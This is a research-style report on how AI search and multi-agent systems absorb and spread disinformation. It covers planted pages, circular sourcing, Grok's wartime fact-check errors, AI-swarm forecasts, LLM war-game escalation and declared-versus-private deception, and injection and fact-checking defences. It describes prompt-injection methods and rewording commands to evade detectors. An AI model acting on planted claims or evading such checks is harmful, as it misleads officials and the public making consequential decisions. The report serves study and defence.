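An AI answer can also become a source for other agents. Suppose the official's agent reads the false report of shelling and includes it in a brief. The ministry then publishes a statement, based on the brief, that mentions "reports of overnight attacks", and a newspaper quotes it. The next morning, the agent finds the statement and the article, and both seem to confirm the original page, although both came from it.

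This circular sourcing has the same effect as information laundering, but nobody has to intend it. A single assistant could create a similar loop by saving its own mistaken conclusion and later treating it as fact, which would be like memory poisoning without an attacker.

An incident from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran shows the first part of the loop. Posts spread online falsely claiming that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six of them repeated it as fact. The AI-run accounts of Grok and Perplexity on X also said it was true, and Perplexity's post cited "multiple credible reports".

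Another agent could retrieve those posts and treat them as independent fact-checks. However, no published study appears to have followed a false claim from one AI system's answer into a second system's search results and then into that system's answer. Two systems might also repeat the same claim because both read the original page. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking whether later answers contain a detail that only the first system added, such as an invented name.

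### Agents that accept one another's messages

Some systems divide a task between several agents. One might search the news, another summarise the results and a third write the brief. The third agent may see only the summary, so a claim can lose its source when it passes from one agent to another, just as it can in one agent's notes. Luo and colleagues point out that finished research reports can also go to other agents, which may treat them as settled conclusions.

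Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far information spreads through different networks of agents. They gave a neutral codeword to one of five agents and counted how many repeated or relied on it after five rounds. In a star, where a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, the codeword reached 100% of the agents. It reached an average of 92% in a chain and 98% in a mesh, where every agent can read the others' messages. The agents had no reason to doubt a codeword, so these rates measure how easily information travels.

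Xie and colleagues described the spread with a model similar to those for infectious diseases. If m other agents already repeat the claim to an agent, and each message has a chance β of persuading it, then

P(agent adopts the claim in the next round) = 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

For the mesh, the best estimate of β, the chance that one message persuades an agent, was 0.37. Messages from four agents would therefore succeed 84% of the time (1 − 0.63⁴). In the model, each message is a new chance to persuade, even though all four agents got the claim from the same place. If agents behave this way, repetition inside the group has much the same effect as the ten copied pages.

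The researchers then tested an actual error, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. They put it in the first agent's standing instructions, and it reached every agent in five of six widely used frameworks. Some of these systems had an agent that reviewed the work. In two star-shaped systems, an error that started with the central agent reached every agent, while one that started with an outer agent had infection rates of only 10% and 16%.

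In most combinations of framework and task, false claims sent as ordinary messages entered the final product less than 12% of the time. The rate rose to between 32% and 100% when the attacker made the claim seem authoritative by presenting it as company policy or an urgent security fix.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which no agent was trying to deceive the others. Three agents running the same model debated a question after one, two or all three had read a false passage. The researchers compared the debate with a majority vote among three separate runs of the model that had read the same passages but could not discuss them.

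When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never clearly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. During a debate, the misinformed agent can change the answers of the other two, who could otherwise outvote it. When two or all three agents were misinformed, debate was sometimes better, by up to 24 percentage points.

The misinformed agent caused harm mainly because it disagreed with the others more often. When they disagreed with it, they adopted its answer no more often than that of any other agent they disagreed with. They also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%). These rates are probably high for ordinary false text, because the debates used only passages that two other models had classified as supporting the wrong answer.

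For the ceasefire brief, these results favour having several agents research the question separately before comparing answers. But this helps only if they find different evidence. In a data void, all three may retrieve the same planted page, and a unanimous vote would then be no better than one agent's answer.

Agents can also distort a story as they retell it. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) tested agents with 21 personas as they passed on news from ten fields. On average, every persona's version crossed the study's threshold for a "lie", and stories about crime had the highest distortion score. But the personas included sensationalist news agencies and brand promoters, so the results don't apply to agents instructed to summarise accurately.

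### Grok's public fact-checks in wartime

Since March 2025, users of X have been able to tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, and ask whether a post is true. Grok replies in public, so its mistakes can reach people who never asked.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) is based on about 450,000 posts that Grok published from 12 to 15 June 2025. A language model identified nearly 130,000 as related to the conflict, and almost half of these dealt with verification or misinformation.

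One AI-generated video, supposedly of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. Its uploader insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok, which contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok under the post, and it replied 312 times. Before X displayed a community note (a correction written by users), Grok accepted in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. It sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and described captions that weren't there.

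In another case, Grok relied on accurate reports from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek when it wrongly classified an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings as real. The reports were good evidence that strikes had taken place, but they gave little reason to think this video was authentic. In terms of the worked example, they would multiply the odds that the video was real by a number close to one.

Grok began citing the community note within about a minute of the note's earliest known appearance and used it 67 times to reject the airport video, though it still accepted the video in some later replies. The quick improvement suggests that one visible correction can help a great deal, but a false note might spread just as quickly.

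Grok also handled some claims consistently. In more than 170 replies, it said it couldn't verify a story that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab didn't calculate an error rate for all 130,000 posts, and the viral videos it examined may have been harder cases than most. It documented Grok publicly endorsing false claims during a war, but not how many people read the replies or changed their minds because of them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that social media and chatbot companies had not shared data on how often people ask chatbots about current events. A Reuters Institute survey found that about 7% of respondents across dozens of countries used AI to get news.

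Grok made the same kind of error during the 2026 war with Iran. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*, from the Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh, describes how pro-government accounts presented a video of an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza as Iranian strikes on Israel. Grok told users that the video was recent footage from Tehran. It also gave users conflicting answers about an AI-generated video of Iranians pledging allegiance to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei.

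Grok has also passed on corrections. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines a year of Grok replies that mention Factnameh and reports that some were accurate and cited professional fact-checkers. Replies that name a fact-checker are probably accurate more often than most, so this sample can't show how often Grok was right overall.

### The forecast of AI swarms

The examples so far involve a few copied pages, small groups of agents or one chatbot. A 2026 paper in *Science*, led by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, argues that "malicious AI swarms" could run thousands of synthetic accounts with lasting identities and memories, infiltrate online communities, and adapt their messages to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older botnets mostly repeated slogans, but a swarm could make it look as if a whole community agreed.

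*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a partly new team, reviews how much of this has happened. It finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The table separates the parts of the argument.

| Link in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI helps a propaganda campaign publish more | Observed: article output rose when one state-backed campaign adopted AI |
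| The articles remain credible | A survey experiment on that campaign detected no loss of credibility |
| Small models can cheaply write political messages for many personas | Shown in experiments, but untested in coordinated real campaigns |
| Many agents coordinate and adapt with little supervision | The components exist, but there is no clear evidence of such campaigns at scale |
| Swarms create a false consensus that damages democracy | Forecast |

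The observed campaign supports only the first two links. Its rise in output coincided with the use of AI, but that doesn't prove AI caused the rise. Schroeder and colleagues expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. People would supply local knowledge, strategy and access to platforms, while AI systems would translate, vary the messages and maintain the personas.

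A swarm could affect search agents as well as human readers. A thousand accounts with different names, histories and writing styles would look like separate sources, and an agent would have little reason to treat them as copies. This is an inference from the experiments on false agreement, none of which tested anything so large.

Schroeder and colleagues also consider how such claims might reach people offline, particularly in Mali and Ethiopia. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio is the most common source of news in the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed. This limits a swarm's direct reach, but journalists, officials and politicians are more likely to be online. A radio presenter who repeats a view that seems popular online may leave out the account names and posting patterns that could have exposed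 it as artificial. Observers who judge public opinion from social media could also mistake such a view for a popular one.

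## How a misled agent can change a political, military or financial decision

An agent that has accepted a false claim can repeat it in a briefing, recommend an action for somebody to approve, or act on it alone. The chance of catching the error differs in each case, and a deadline reduces it in all three. According to press reports, US officials called off the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 after finding that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. Nobody has reported that disinformation caused the mistake, and the evidence that a planted web page could trigger a similar operation is mostly indirect.

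### When the agent briefs a person

In the ceasefire example, the official reads the brief and makes the decision herself. She could catch the invented bombardment by phoning the monitors, opening the cited page or asking a colleague with other sources in the region. Because these checks take time and the decision is due by evening, she will probably check only the claims that look doubtful, and a fluent brief gives her little reason to doubt any of them.

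A false page can change her decision even if the agent treats it with proper scepticism. Suppose she considers sending the convoy into shelling 20 times as bad as holding it back for a day without cause. She should then hold it back whenever

P(shelling) × 20 > (1 − P(shelling)) × 1

This is true if the probability of shelling is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a page that a propagandist published on 20% of quiet nights raised the probability from 2% to about 7.5%. The agent would be right to call the page probably false, but the page would still have changed the official's decision from sending the convoy to holding it.

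The attack becomes less effective if the propagandist overuses it. If the propagandist published such a page on more than about a third of quiet nights, and the agent knew this, the probability would stay below 4.8%. More time would also help the official, because she could ask the monitors before deciding.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an AI error spread through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. They cite four anonymous sources. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI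 again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

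Reports based on CNN's story disagree about whether the chatbot or the analyst combined public information with secret signals intelligence. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* says the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied the combined material. If the chatbot gathered the material itself, it was working much like a search agent. Otherwise, it only misread what the analyst gave it. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

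The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An agent's notes can lose the source of a claim in the same way, but these readers had learned to trust the format.

The officials who went back to the evidence stopped the operation, though very late. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks, if any, were made before the report reached the people preparing to board. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that several sources thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. Both claims are the impressions of anonymous officials, and nobody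 has published measurements to support them.

Checking the source worked here, but it might have failed against disinformation. It shows when a chatbot has invented or misread something, because the source won't support the claim. A planted document would match the chatbot's report, so the officials would have needed other evidence to catch the error, such as an inspection at the ship's last port.

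### What governments are known to use

US officials have said the most in public about their use of AI. The memo announcing the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026, quoted by Hindustan Times, ordered the department to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels". The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar.

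That is over 40% of the workforce, though average use seems light. "Tens of millions" of prompts works out to between three and 15 per person per month. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the platform lets personnel "conduct deep research", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The published totals don't show how many prompts used that function or how many answers went into a briefing.

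In a press report reposted on Slashdot as *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare*, a military spokesman said that AI helped analysts in the Iran operations narrow down what to focus on and organise information. The campaign also used Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital control platform. Because such systems help choose what analysts look at, the suppression of sources that Greshake and colleagues described would be a risk here too.

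Analysts who work from public sources are the most exposed to planted pages. The clearest account of AI use in open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or commercially available material, is an older one in Fortune (2024). It reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that wrote annotated summaries of such material and answered follow-up questions. The CIA's chief technology officer at the time compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" because it tends to make things up.

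Evidence about China mostly concerns its intentions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These documents show what the military wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received or used. Two experts told Euronews (2026) that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military.

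*Artificial Eyes*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, draws on Chinese military publications, patents and procurement records. The company considers that Chinese counterintelligence organisations could use generative AI to make open-source information less useful to foreign analysts. A state would then be using the kind of attack this report describes against another state's intelligence service, but the company does not present this as an operation it has observed.

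### When a person approves the agent's recommendation

Instead of briefing the official, the agent might propose an action, such as "hold the convoy", and ask her to approve it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) offers a military example in which a staff officer gives a model data about Russian troop movements and asks it to suggest ways to deter an attack. If the data included a false report, the commander would receive a list of options based on it. The commander might debate the options without asking whether the troops had moved.

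Approval works as a check only if the approver can see the evidence, has time to examine it and feels free to refuse. Suppose an officer must deal with 60 requests in three hours, and opening the sources behind one request takes ten minutes. The officer can check only 18 requests and must approve or reject the other 42 without checking the agent's sources. If a faster agent doubled the number of requests, 102 would go unchecked, so greater speed can weaken the check even when the officer's judgement stays the same.

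People's willingness to accept a machine's advice also depends on what they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and participants' confidence also mattered.

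These results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make an approver more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public on a simple task, so the experiment can't show how often an intelligence analyst would accept a false report under a real deadline. It also didn't involve false evidence planted by a third party.

An agent can also give more advice than people have time to check. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in which an AI system and a group of people each played the US National Security Council. The AI system produced long lists that addressed nearly every angle, while the people focused on the most pressing issues. Some of the AI system's ideas were useful, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid that the people hadn't considered. However,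 someone approving 30 recommendations has less time for each one than someone approving five, so they can more easily miss one based on a false report.

Formal rules may not specify how carefully a person must check an AI's output. Outlook India reports that a source familiar with US military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a person involved in AI-assisted targeting would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. The military spokesman quoted by Slashdot said that the military's use of AI follows a rigorous process in line with policy and the law. Both statements can be true, because a process can require a person's approval without specifying what that person must check.

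### When the agent acts alone

If the ministry has connected the agent to its mail system, the agent can send the stop order to the drivers before anyone reads the brief. Only limits set in advance can then prevent the error. The ministry could deny the agent permission to send orders, require a second independent source, or delay the order for an hour so that somebody can cancel it. But organisations automate decisions largely to save time, so they will be tempted to remove any limit that slows the system down.

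It also matters whether anyone can undo the action, since a stopped convoy can set off again the next day but a missile strike can't be reversed.

Two incidents show how a false input can change automated or rule-bound decisions. Neither involved a language model, so they are precedents for the problem but not evidence of how often agents fail.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as quickly once the news agency and the White House denied the story. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility.

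Trading programs that read news and others that react to falling prices probably both sped up the fall, but people were selling too, and it is unclear how much each group contributed. The post came from a genuine and normally reliable account, so checking the source's identity would not have exposed it as false. Waiting for a second source could have prevented the error, but a trader who waited would have sold later than competitors if the story had been true. The market recovered so fast partly because reporters at the White House could see that nothing had happened, and a report about a remote border village would be harder to refute.

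The second incident took place on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. In November 2025 it offered a bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. The rules, in *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, defined capture using a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. If any part of a particular intersection was red on the map by 11:59 p.m. Washington time on 15 November, the answer was yes. The result would stand even if Russia later lost control.

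The Institute for the Study of War confirmed in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to its Ukraine map on the night of 15 to 16 November. Staff removed the edit before the next day's work began. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, the edit showed Russian control of an intersection shortly before a Polymarket market closed, and Polymarket paid out. Users had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%. To make that much, they must have paid about 0.3 cents per dollar of payout, a price that implies a probability of about 0.3%.

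Several details are uncertain. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* was the first report to link the edit to the bet. It places the advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington and many hours before the night the institute named. The institute didn't mention gambling in its statement. It removed one researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and a single source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired, but the institute didn't confirm this. No public evidence shows that he placed a bet or took money from someone who did.

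The cause of the payout is clearer than the motive for the edit. The result depended on the colour of one map at one moment, and the rules provided no way to reverse it after a correction. Requiring a second map to agree might have prevented the payout. The institute now adds a note to the map while its team makes changes, and another when the changes are final. An agent could wait for the final note before using the map, though a dishonest employee with enough access might be able to alter the notes too.

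Betting also gives people outside government a reason to falsify news about a war. In mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 active bets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). The most popular bet, on whether there would be a ceasefire by the end of the year, had drawn $44 million. So in the ceasefire example, the person who invents the bombardment might be a gambler with no interest in the convoy.

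### What crisis simulations have tested

Researchers have mostly used simulated crises to test whether language models escalate conflicts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which models controlled eight imaginary nations. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons.

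In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

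No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. Deadlines changed which model won. Against the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Each percentage comes from only four to eight games, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. But an organisation that tests a model only without deadlines may learn little about how it behaves under one.

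The models in this simulation did face deception, because an opponent could announce one thing and do another. The software also created random accidents by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one. The player responsible knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action and had to guess the reason. The opponent's actions in the game were always real. A model could misread the intentions behind them, which is a serious danger in a crisis but differs from believing in an attack that never took place.

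Payne also summarises an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the US and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. That sensitivity suggests a false report could change a model's choice, though the experiment did not test false reports.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) manipulated the information given to models. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models for tactical decisions. One test deleted between 20% and 80% of the tactical details, and the models' performance fell badly. Another added contradictory reports from seemingly credible sources, which is close to what a planted page does.

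Li and colleagues graded each plan on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of forces, which makes the results hard to apply to disinformation. A low score shows that a plan was poor, but an attacker usually wants a particular decision. A false report could make a model pick the attacker's preferred target without lowering the score much, or cause a bad decision that doesn't help the attacker. Each scenario is also separate, so the test can't show whether an early error grows as the other side responds.

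The table compares the designs. The fourth study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), had nine models play a game between two imaginary countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons.

| Study | What varied | Planted false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | The model and the opening situation | No |
| Payne | The models, the stakes and the deadline | No, but opponents could bluff |
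| Li and colleagues | Missing details and contradictory reports, among other conditions | Contradictory reports, in separate tactical decisions |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | The language of the prompt | No |

None of these studies planted a false report in an agent's sources and followed its effect through a developing crisis to a decision. The design of the language experiment would suit such a test, because the researchers gave every model the same history up to the final round, so only the language could explain a difference in the last move. A researcher could do the same with a false report of a bombardment, including it in only half of the runs. Agents would have to find the report through a search and brief the person or model making the decision.

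Such a test would need many more runs than most war games provide. For example, researchers would need about 200 runs with a false report and 200 without it to detect reliably that the report raises the rate of military retaliation from 10% to 20%. That many runs would be affordable with models but expensive with experienced officials. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with and without a deadline, and with and without a second channel such as a phone call to the monitors.

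### The argument over geopolitical harm

CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, published an imagined scenario in which a dozen senior officials in Washington watch an AI system confirm that an adversary has broken a ceasefire. Sensor data suggests artillery movement, a video seems to show explosions, and several verification systems agree, but all of this evidence could be fake. The scenario resembles the ceasefire example in this report, which is also a thought experiment.

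This attack is also much harder to carry out than planting a web page, because the adversary would have to falsify sensor data, video and several checking systems at once. CEPA supports its argument with claims about how agents behave on "OpenClaw", which it calls an online forum. But OpenClaw is software for running agents, so this part of the article is weak evidence.

The usual reply is that governments cross-check their sources and have always faced deception. The ship case partly supports this, since officials found the error before anyone boarded. CEPA concedes that people in its scenario might ask whether the information was outdated or the sources were independent. A government with satellites, diplomats and intercepted communications can compare a web report with evidence that the attacker can't easily tamper with.

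However, extra human checks add little if they all depend on the same evidence. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of false reports. If they work from separate evidence and their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the false reports. If both read the same brief and open the same planted page, the second reviewer may catch nothing that the first missed, and up to 30% of false reports get through. Allied governments could have the same problem if their agents run on the same model and search the same web.

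Institutions with experience of deception have also been deceived. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim came largely from an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. Large agencies with many experts passed it on, and no AI was involved. This weakens the claim that institutions reliably catch false reports, but it also shows that agents would add to an old problem.

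Agents may change how quickly this happens and how many people are exposed. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, argue that the danger grows when agents make decisions faster than people can oversee them, and recommend procedures for verifying information before it influences a decision. By contrast, the Pentagon said in its January strategy that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. That may be a reasonable judgement about buying technology, but applying it to a single intelligence report would discourage late checks like the one that stopped the boarding.

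The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, an opinion article, argues that AI summaries can finish laundering a false story by presenting it to analysts and policymakers as neutral information. It cites Storm-1516, a Russian operation that has produced more than 190 known false stories since 2023. An agent therefore has plenty of false material to find, but this count isn't evidence that any government acted on a summary of it.

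Serious harm seems more likely when an organisation has little to check an agent's findings against. An aid organisation or a small foreign ministry may have no satellites and no staff near the border, so the agent's search results could be most of what it knows. Its decisions are smaller than those about war between great powers, but people can still die if it wrongly delays a convoy.

Elections have even fewer institutional checks, because each voter decides alone. About a third of Storm-1516's stories concern elections in other countries, according to The Cipher Brief. One misled voter almost never changes a result, so an attacker would need either a very close race or a way to get the same false answer to many people. Rickli and Knappe cite a simulation in which 500 AI agents coordinated to promote a candidate on an imitation social network. It shows that agents can organise a campaign,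 but it included no voters whose choices could change.

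## Defences built into agents

Developers can make it hard for an outsider to give an agent orders, but they have no equally dependable way to stop it from accepting false claims. Defences against false content compare claims, sources or answers with one another, so they work best where reliable evidence is plentiful and worst in a data void. An agent therefore also needs limits on what it may do with unconfirmed claims.

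### Detecting planted instructions

Developers can mark outside text, train models to give priority to the user's words, and have a second model inspect each page for commands. All three defences depend on the attack containing an instruction.

Luo and colleagues tested a model that inspected every page in their shopping simulation. It discarded every page with a planted command and kept every genuine page, and the share of reports that put the attacker's product first fell from 3.1% to zero. The commands were easy to find, since each was a plain sentence addressed to AI assistants at the end of a page. Inspecting every page increased the text the models processed by about 69%. That is a lot of extra processing to remove a 3.1% risk of a bad shopping recommendation, though it might be justified for an agent that can send money.

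An attacker who knows how a detector works can reword a command until the detector misses it. Luo and colleagues point out that attacks adapted this way have repeatedly broken published defences against prompt injection.

### CaMeL and fixed plans

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defence that doesn't depend on recognising commands. Luo and colleagues group it with other designs that fix an agent's control flow (the order of its steps) before the agent reads any untrusted text.

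Suppose the official asks her agent to read the monitors' log and email a summary to the convoy team. Before opening the log, the system fixes a plan containing only the steps needed for that task. If someone has inserted a command in the log to forward the ministry's archive to a stranger, the plan has no step for doing so.

Writing an agent's plan before it reads any pages works as a defence only if the system can write the plan without knowing what the pages contain. Sending an email usually meets that condition, but research doesn't, because a deep-research agent is useful only if it can change its plan in response to what it reads. Luo and colleagues conclude that such designs can protect actions outside the research, such as sending a report, but not the direction of the research.

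The fixed plan would not stop a false entry in the log. The agent would open the right log, summarise the invented shelling accurately and send the summary to the right people. If the plan included a condition, such as sending a stop order when the log records shelling, the false entry would trigger the order without breaking any rule. Schlichtkrull, citing the CaMeL paper, writes that attacks with "no consequences on the data flow" are outside the scope of traditional injection defences.

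An instruction detector would miss the entry too, because nothing in it is addressed to the agent. Neither defence checks whether a statement is true. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which filters for unusual wording, safety classifiers and paraphrasing caught none of the manipulation that worked through a text's meaning. People are no better at judging from the words alone, and Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts detected deception no more often than chance.

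Even if an agent could detect every false statement, true but distracting evidence could still make it less accurate. In another study that Luo and colleagues describe, adding such evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average.

### Fact-checking a report of shelling

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents check what they read in five steps, much as professional fact-checkers do. The agent chooses which claims to check, finds evidence, assesses the sources, judges whether each claim is true, and explains the judgment to the user. If the draft of the ceasefire brief contains 40 factual claims, for example, the agent might choose to check the claim that shells hit the border village at 3 a.m. and killed four people.

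The agent doesn't have the resources to investigate all 40 claims, so it skips those that are nearly certain or have little effect on the decision. It checks the shelling claim first because that claim could stop the convoy and comes from a single page. An agent that picked claims that sounded doubtful might never check a false claim that was fluently written.

The agent works out what other evidence should exist if the attack happened, such as an entry in the monitors' log, a hospital report or posts from residents, and searches for it. This is better than searching for the article's own wording, which might lead back to the same publisher. The agent can also consult existing fact-checks. Researchers treat this as cheating in tests, because no fact-check may exist when a claim first appears. Schlichtkrull still recommends it for working agents, because false claims often recur. Existing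 fact-checks could expose an old story with a new date, but probably not a newly invented one.

Next, the agent checks who runs each source and how those people could know what happened. If the monitors have a post two kilometres from the village, they would probably have heard the shells. A log that records no shelling is then strong evidence against the report, but it is weak evidence if their nearest post is 60 kilometres away. The site that reported the attack might be a month old and have no named staff, in which case the agent has no record to judge it by.

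The agent then chooses a verdict. Fact-checking tests commonly allow four: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. The nearby post would justify "refuted" and the distant one "not enough evidence". Schlichtkrull stresses that an agent needs rules for what to do when evidence is missing or contradictory. Without them, the agent might treat "not enough evidence" as permission to repeat the claim.

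Finally, the agent explains its answer. It might write that one site with no named staff reports shelling at 3 a.m., that a monitoring post two kilometres away recorded none, and that it found no hospital report of casualties. The official can then see whom to phone. Schlichtkrull cites research in which explanations made people less likely to rely too much on AI, provided the explanations were easy to understand.

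These defences make the agent slower and more expensive. They also reveal more about what the user wants to know. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment called MosaicLeaks, in which a model given only an agent's search queries could infer the purpose of the research and the answers to private questions. An observer who saw a burst of searches about one village might work out where the convoy is going.

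### How accurate automated fact-checking is

Schlichtkrull's figure of 60% to 65% for current systems comes from a 2024 competition that Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. Teams received claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, and their systems had to find evidence and choose one of the four verdicts for each claim. The best of the 21 entries scored 63% and the runner-up 57%, so only the winner scored within that range.

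The score was stricter than ordinary accuracy because a claim counted only if the verdict was right and the evidence sufficiently resembled what human annotators had found. A system that reached the right verdict using different evidence might get no credit. Other conditions made the task easier. Most teams searched a collection assembled by the organisers, with an average of 955 documents per claim, including the annotators' own evidence. For some claims, it also contained a human fact-check of the same claim by mistake.

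Newer results look inconsistent until one compares what each test counted.

The 2025 competition used a new method of scoring evidence, and *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), by the winning team, reports a top score of 33%. This doesn't show that systems got worse, because the organisers' own simple system came first with 50% on the old scoring method but tied for last with 20% on the new one. A 2026 competition covered claims that combine images and text, and the winner scored 54.6%, according to Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*.

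In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions that an agent consults as it works. With these instructions, four models scored between 69.1% and 76.9% on verdicts alone, 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points higher than the same system without them.

| Test | What counted as correct | Best result |
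|---|---|---|
| 2024 competition | Right verdict and evidence like the annotators' | 63% |
| 2025 competition | Right verdict and evidence, with a new scoring method | 33% |
| Guidelines experiment, 2026 | Right verdict only | 76.9% |
| Image and text competition, 2026 | Right verdict and good enough evidence | 54.6% |

Most of the benefit of the guidelines came from better searching. In earlier tests, agents chose the right verdict for 54.2% to 72.8% of claims when they had to find their own evidence, compared with more than 81.6% when researchers gave them evidence that people had selected. Agents therefore seem to be worse at finding evidence than at judging it, which is a problem for questions in a data void, where reliable evidence is scarce.

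The 76.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because about 61% of the claims in that test were false, and a program that always answered "refuted" would match that figure. The model with the highest accuracy scored only 47.7% on a measure that gives each of the four verdicts equal weight. It probably struggled with the two rarest verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence", and one of those will often be the right verdict for a fresh report of shelling.

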